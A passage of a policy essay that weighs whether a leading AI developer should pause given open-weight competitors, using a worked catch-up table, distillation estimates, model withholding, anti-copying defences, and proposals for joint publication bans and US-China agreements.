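A simple example shows what a leader gives up by pausing. Suppose a closed developer is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, and both improve by 15 points a year. Ignoring other developers for now, open-weight models need 6.4 months to reach the leader's present level.

The table shows how that date changes if the leader pauses or slows down, and how far ahead it is when the date arrives.

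| What the leader does | Open-weight progress per year | Months until open-weight models reach the leader's present level | Leader's advantage on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 15 points a year | 15 points | 6.4 | 8 points |
| Stops for six weeks, then continues | 15 points | 6.4 | 6.3 points |
| Slows to 10 points a year | 15 points | 6.4 | 5.3 points |
| Stops | 15 points | 6.4 | None |
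| Stops, and open-weight progress halves | 7.5 points | 12.8 | None |

Continuing doesn't delay the date in any of these cases. If the leader's present model is dangerous, people will be able to download something equally dangerous in 6.4 months, even if the leader works as hard as it can. Continuing does give the leader a stronger model that somebody can still withdraw.

The leader could stop completely for 6.4 months before an open-weight developer drew level, or it could slow to 10 points a year, in which case its lead would shrink by 5 points a year and last 19 months. A three-month stop would leave it more than 4 points ahead, if it could then resume at its old speed. So even if the open-weight argument is right about everything else, it limits how long a leader can pause but gives little reason not to pause at all.

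Anthropic's first commitment to delay follows similar reasoning, since it applies only while the company has a significant lead. But a few months may be too short. Amodei writes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the example, the leader could not get a full year if it stopped while others continued, unless open-weight progress slowed sharply.

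### How much followers depend on the leader

The last row of the table matters most, because it assumes that open-weight developers need the leader's work to keep up their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this dependence for Chinese developers, comparing them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. These developers can distill the leader's models, copy its methods, and buy training data that has become cheaper since the leader used it.

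ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, but IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow anyone.

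These figures measure something different from the 6.4 and 12.8 months in the table, although they look similar. A developer that is always 13 months behind still improves as fast as the leader. The estimate shows that following is valuable, but it doesn't show that progress would halve if the leader stopped. IFP also had little evidence, mainly experiments on DeepSeek's R1.

Followers would probably slow down gradually. When a leader stops training but keeps selling access to its last model, others can go on learning from that model until they catch up. Suppose that open-weight developers cover the first 4 of the 8 points at full speed and the rest at half speed. They would draw level after

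3.2 + 6.4 = 9.6 months.

The larger effect would come after that, when they had nobody left to copy.

This dependence weakens the argument for continuing. The more open-weight developers rely on the leader, the more its research speeds them up and the more a pause would slow them down. If they rely on it very little, the leader would lose its advantage by pausing without slowing anyone else. A defender of step 6 therefore needs the dependence to be weak. The evidence suggests that it is substantial for Chinese developers. It may be weaker for Nvidia and Amazon, which can afford to do more of their own research.

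The example also assumes that everyone improves at the same steady pace, which may no longer be true. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the leader in the example gained 30 points a year and open-weight developers stayed at 15, the gap would double to 16 points in 6.4 months. If the leader's discoveries helped open-weight developers reach 30 as well, they would match its present level in 3.2 months. Anthropic takes the second possibility seriously. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said it had kept the causes of the acceleration confidential partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster.

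### When other closed developers carry on

The example leaves out other closed developers. If only the leading company paused, one of them would probably take the lead. If that developer had been one point behind, open-weight developers would be 7 points behind the leader instead of 8, and they could learn from the new leader's models. A pause by one company would therefore neither slow open-weight developers much nor put them in the lead.

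The open-weight argument matters mainly if all the leading closed developers stop together. Competing companies have trouble arranging such a pause among themselves, so it would almost certainly need a law or an agreement between governments. That law or agreement could also include rules about publishing weights. The open-weight argument is therefore strongest in the situation that also offers the best chance of dealing with the problem directly.

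### What continuing would achieve

A leader that continues also raises the level of the models that people can later download. In the example, open-weight models after two years are 22 points above the leader's present level if everyone continues, but 7 points above it if the leader stops and open-weight progress halves. The 15-point difference is a year of progress at the original rate. Someone whose main worry is dangerous models that nobody can recall should find this a strong argument for pausing.

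The best reply is that continuing development also gives defenders stronger models than attackers can download. This helps in fields such as software, where people can repair flaws quickly. But the warning time stays at 6.4 months while models become more capable, so slower defenders such as hospitals fall further behind with each new model.

A lead is also valuable only if someone uses it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. A leader might use its lead to repair widely used software, test its models for longer or persuade governments to act. If it only builds the next model, it will have a similar lead next year and a more dangerous technology to manage.

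#### Too many developers could use the argument

Almost any developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. OpenAI could continue because of xAI, xAI because of Moonshot, and Moonshot because it thinks a few American companies should not control the technology. If they all accept the argument, nobody stops, and each company that continues gives the others more evidence that stopping is pointless.

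A developer's opinion of its own care should count for little, because the companies that most overestimate their care will be the most confident in using the argument. The argument could still be right in some cases, since one developer may really be more careful than the others.

Outside evaluators could test part of the argument. Anthropic has started to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, as Amodei proposed in September. Evaluators with access to several companies could compare the companies' safeguards and judge whether one company's are clearly better. But evaluators inside a closed company can't tell whether its open-weight rivals would publish their next models.

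The argument also needs a limit. If a developer should continue whenever someone worse is close behind, it should continue even when it believes its own next model is likely to cause a catastrophe. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely. That is a sensible limit, but it leaves a large range of risk in which the company could think its model dangerous and still continue because it thought the alternative was worse.

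### Holding back new models

A developer that doesn't want to stop research can withhold its new models from outsiders. Followers then have less to learn from, while the leader keeps improving. ChinaTalk reasons that if following gains Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the real gap may hardly change and might even grow. In the earlier example, if the leader kept gaining 15 points a year while open-weight progress halved, it would be 15.5 points ahead after a year.

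The strategy works less well against rivals that don't need to copy. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and that Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. Customers and defenders also have to wait for better tools, while a small group of employees has sole use of the strongest AI in the world.

Most importantly, withholding a model does not reduce dangers inside the company. An AI system can help build its successor whether or not customers have access to it. To address this, Amodei has proposed delaying the use of new models in AI research. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones, and he wants the law to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects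 that Anthropic decides which research qualifies as safety research.

For an open-weight developer, the equivalent is a longer staged release. Moonshot could host its next model for six months, instead of about twelve days, before publishing the weights, and still do research and earn money from customers. The public would lose much less from this than from a permanent ban on publishing.

### Making models harder to copy

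Leaders can also stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

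These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects people to find ways around the new defences. Some copying also works without the hidden reasoning. When Claude edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action and check whether the finished program works, and a rival can train on those records. The defences may therefore be weakest in programming, where they are most needed because open-weight models are relatively close to the frontier and the skill matters for both hacking and AI research.

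Protection against copying would let a leading developer pause for longer without losing its lead. If it halved the rate of open-weight progress, the leader in the example could stop for 12.8 months before losing its lead, instead of 6.4. A careful developer that thinks it would lose too much by pausing could therefore work on these defences first. The defences would do little about followers who learn from published research or hire the leader's staff.

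### A joint pause that covers publication

An agreement among developers could deal with open weights directly if it both limited the training of stronger models and banned publishing weights above a certain level of danger. A limit on training alone would leave companies free to publish models they had already trained, and some might be tempted to because they would have no new model to sell.

The ban on publication might be easier to enforce than the limit on training, because a company can train a model in secret but can't publish one widely without people noticing. Inspectors wouldn't have to enter every data centre to find out whether a well-known developer had broken its promise not to publish. But discovering a breach wouldn't undo it, so the penalties would have to be severe enough to deter a first breach. The ban would also do little about anonymous leaks.

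Such a ban need not be permanent. Governments could set a date to review it and allow publication if the models turned out to be safe. Developers could keep publishing less capable models in the meantime.

American companies can't easily agree to all this by themselves because, as Amodei notes, some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Mathur, the legislation Amodei proposed in November would let regulators block commercial releases, training and internal use when the risks are unacceptable. Such a law should explicitly cover free downloads. Otherwise a developer could argue that publishing weights isn't a commercial release, and the law might restrain companies that keep their weights private without stopping others from publishing theirs, which can't be undone.

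### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, but ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own developers without losing the lead, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and would have less American work to learn from. If that is right, the United States doesn't have to wait for an agreement with China to act. The conclusion is more convincing for a slowdown than for a complete stop of a year or more, which would use up the lead even on ChinaTalk's more favourable estimates.

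In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in November. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, a hotline could help both governments warn their hosting companies on the same day, but it wouldn't limit what anyone trains or publishes.

A wider agreement faces serious obstacles. Amodei wants to coordinate with China but also to keep the export controls on chips, which Beijing would probably want to discuss in any negotiation about slowing down. He also warns that it would be hard to verify that each side was keeping its promises.

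A narrow agreement not to publish the most dangerous models might be more realistic than a pause on training. The United States and China would each have to stop their companies from releasing such models, but both could keep the models they have. China's draft export controls suggest that it may already want to keep its strongest models at home, and the United States has the same interest in keeping its own away from criminals and hostile states. Other countries with capable developers, such as France, would have to join soon.
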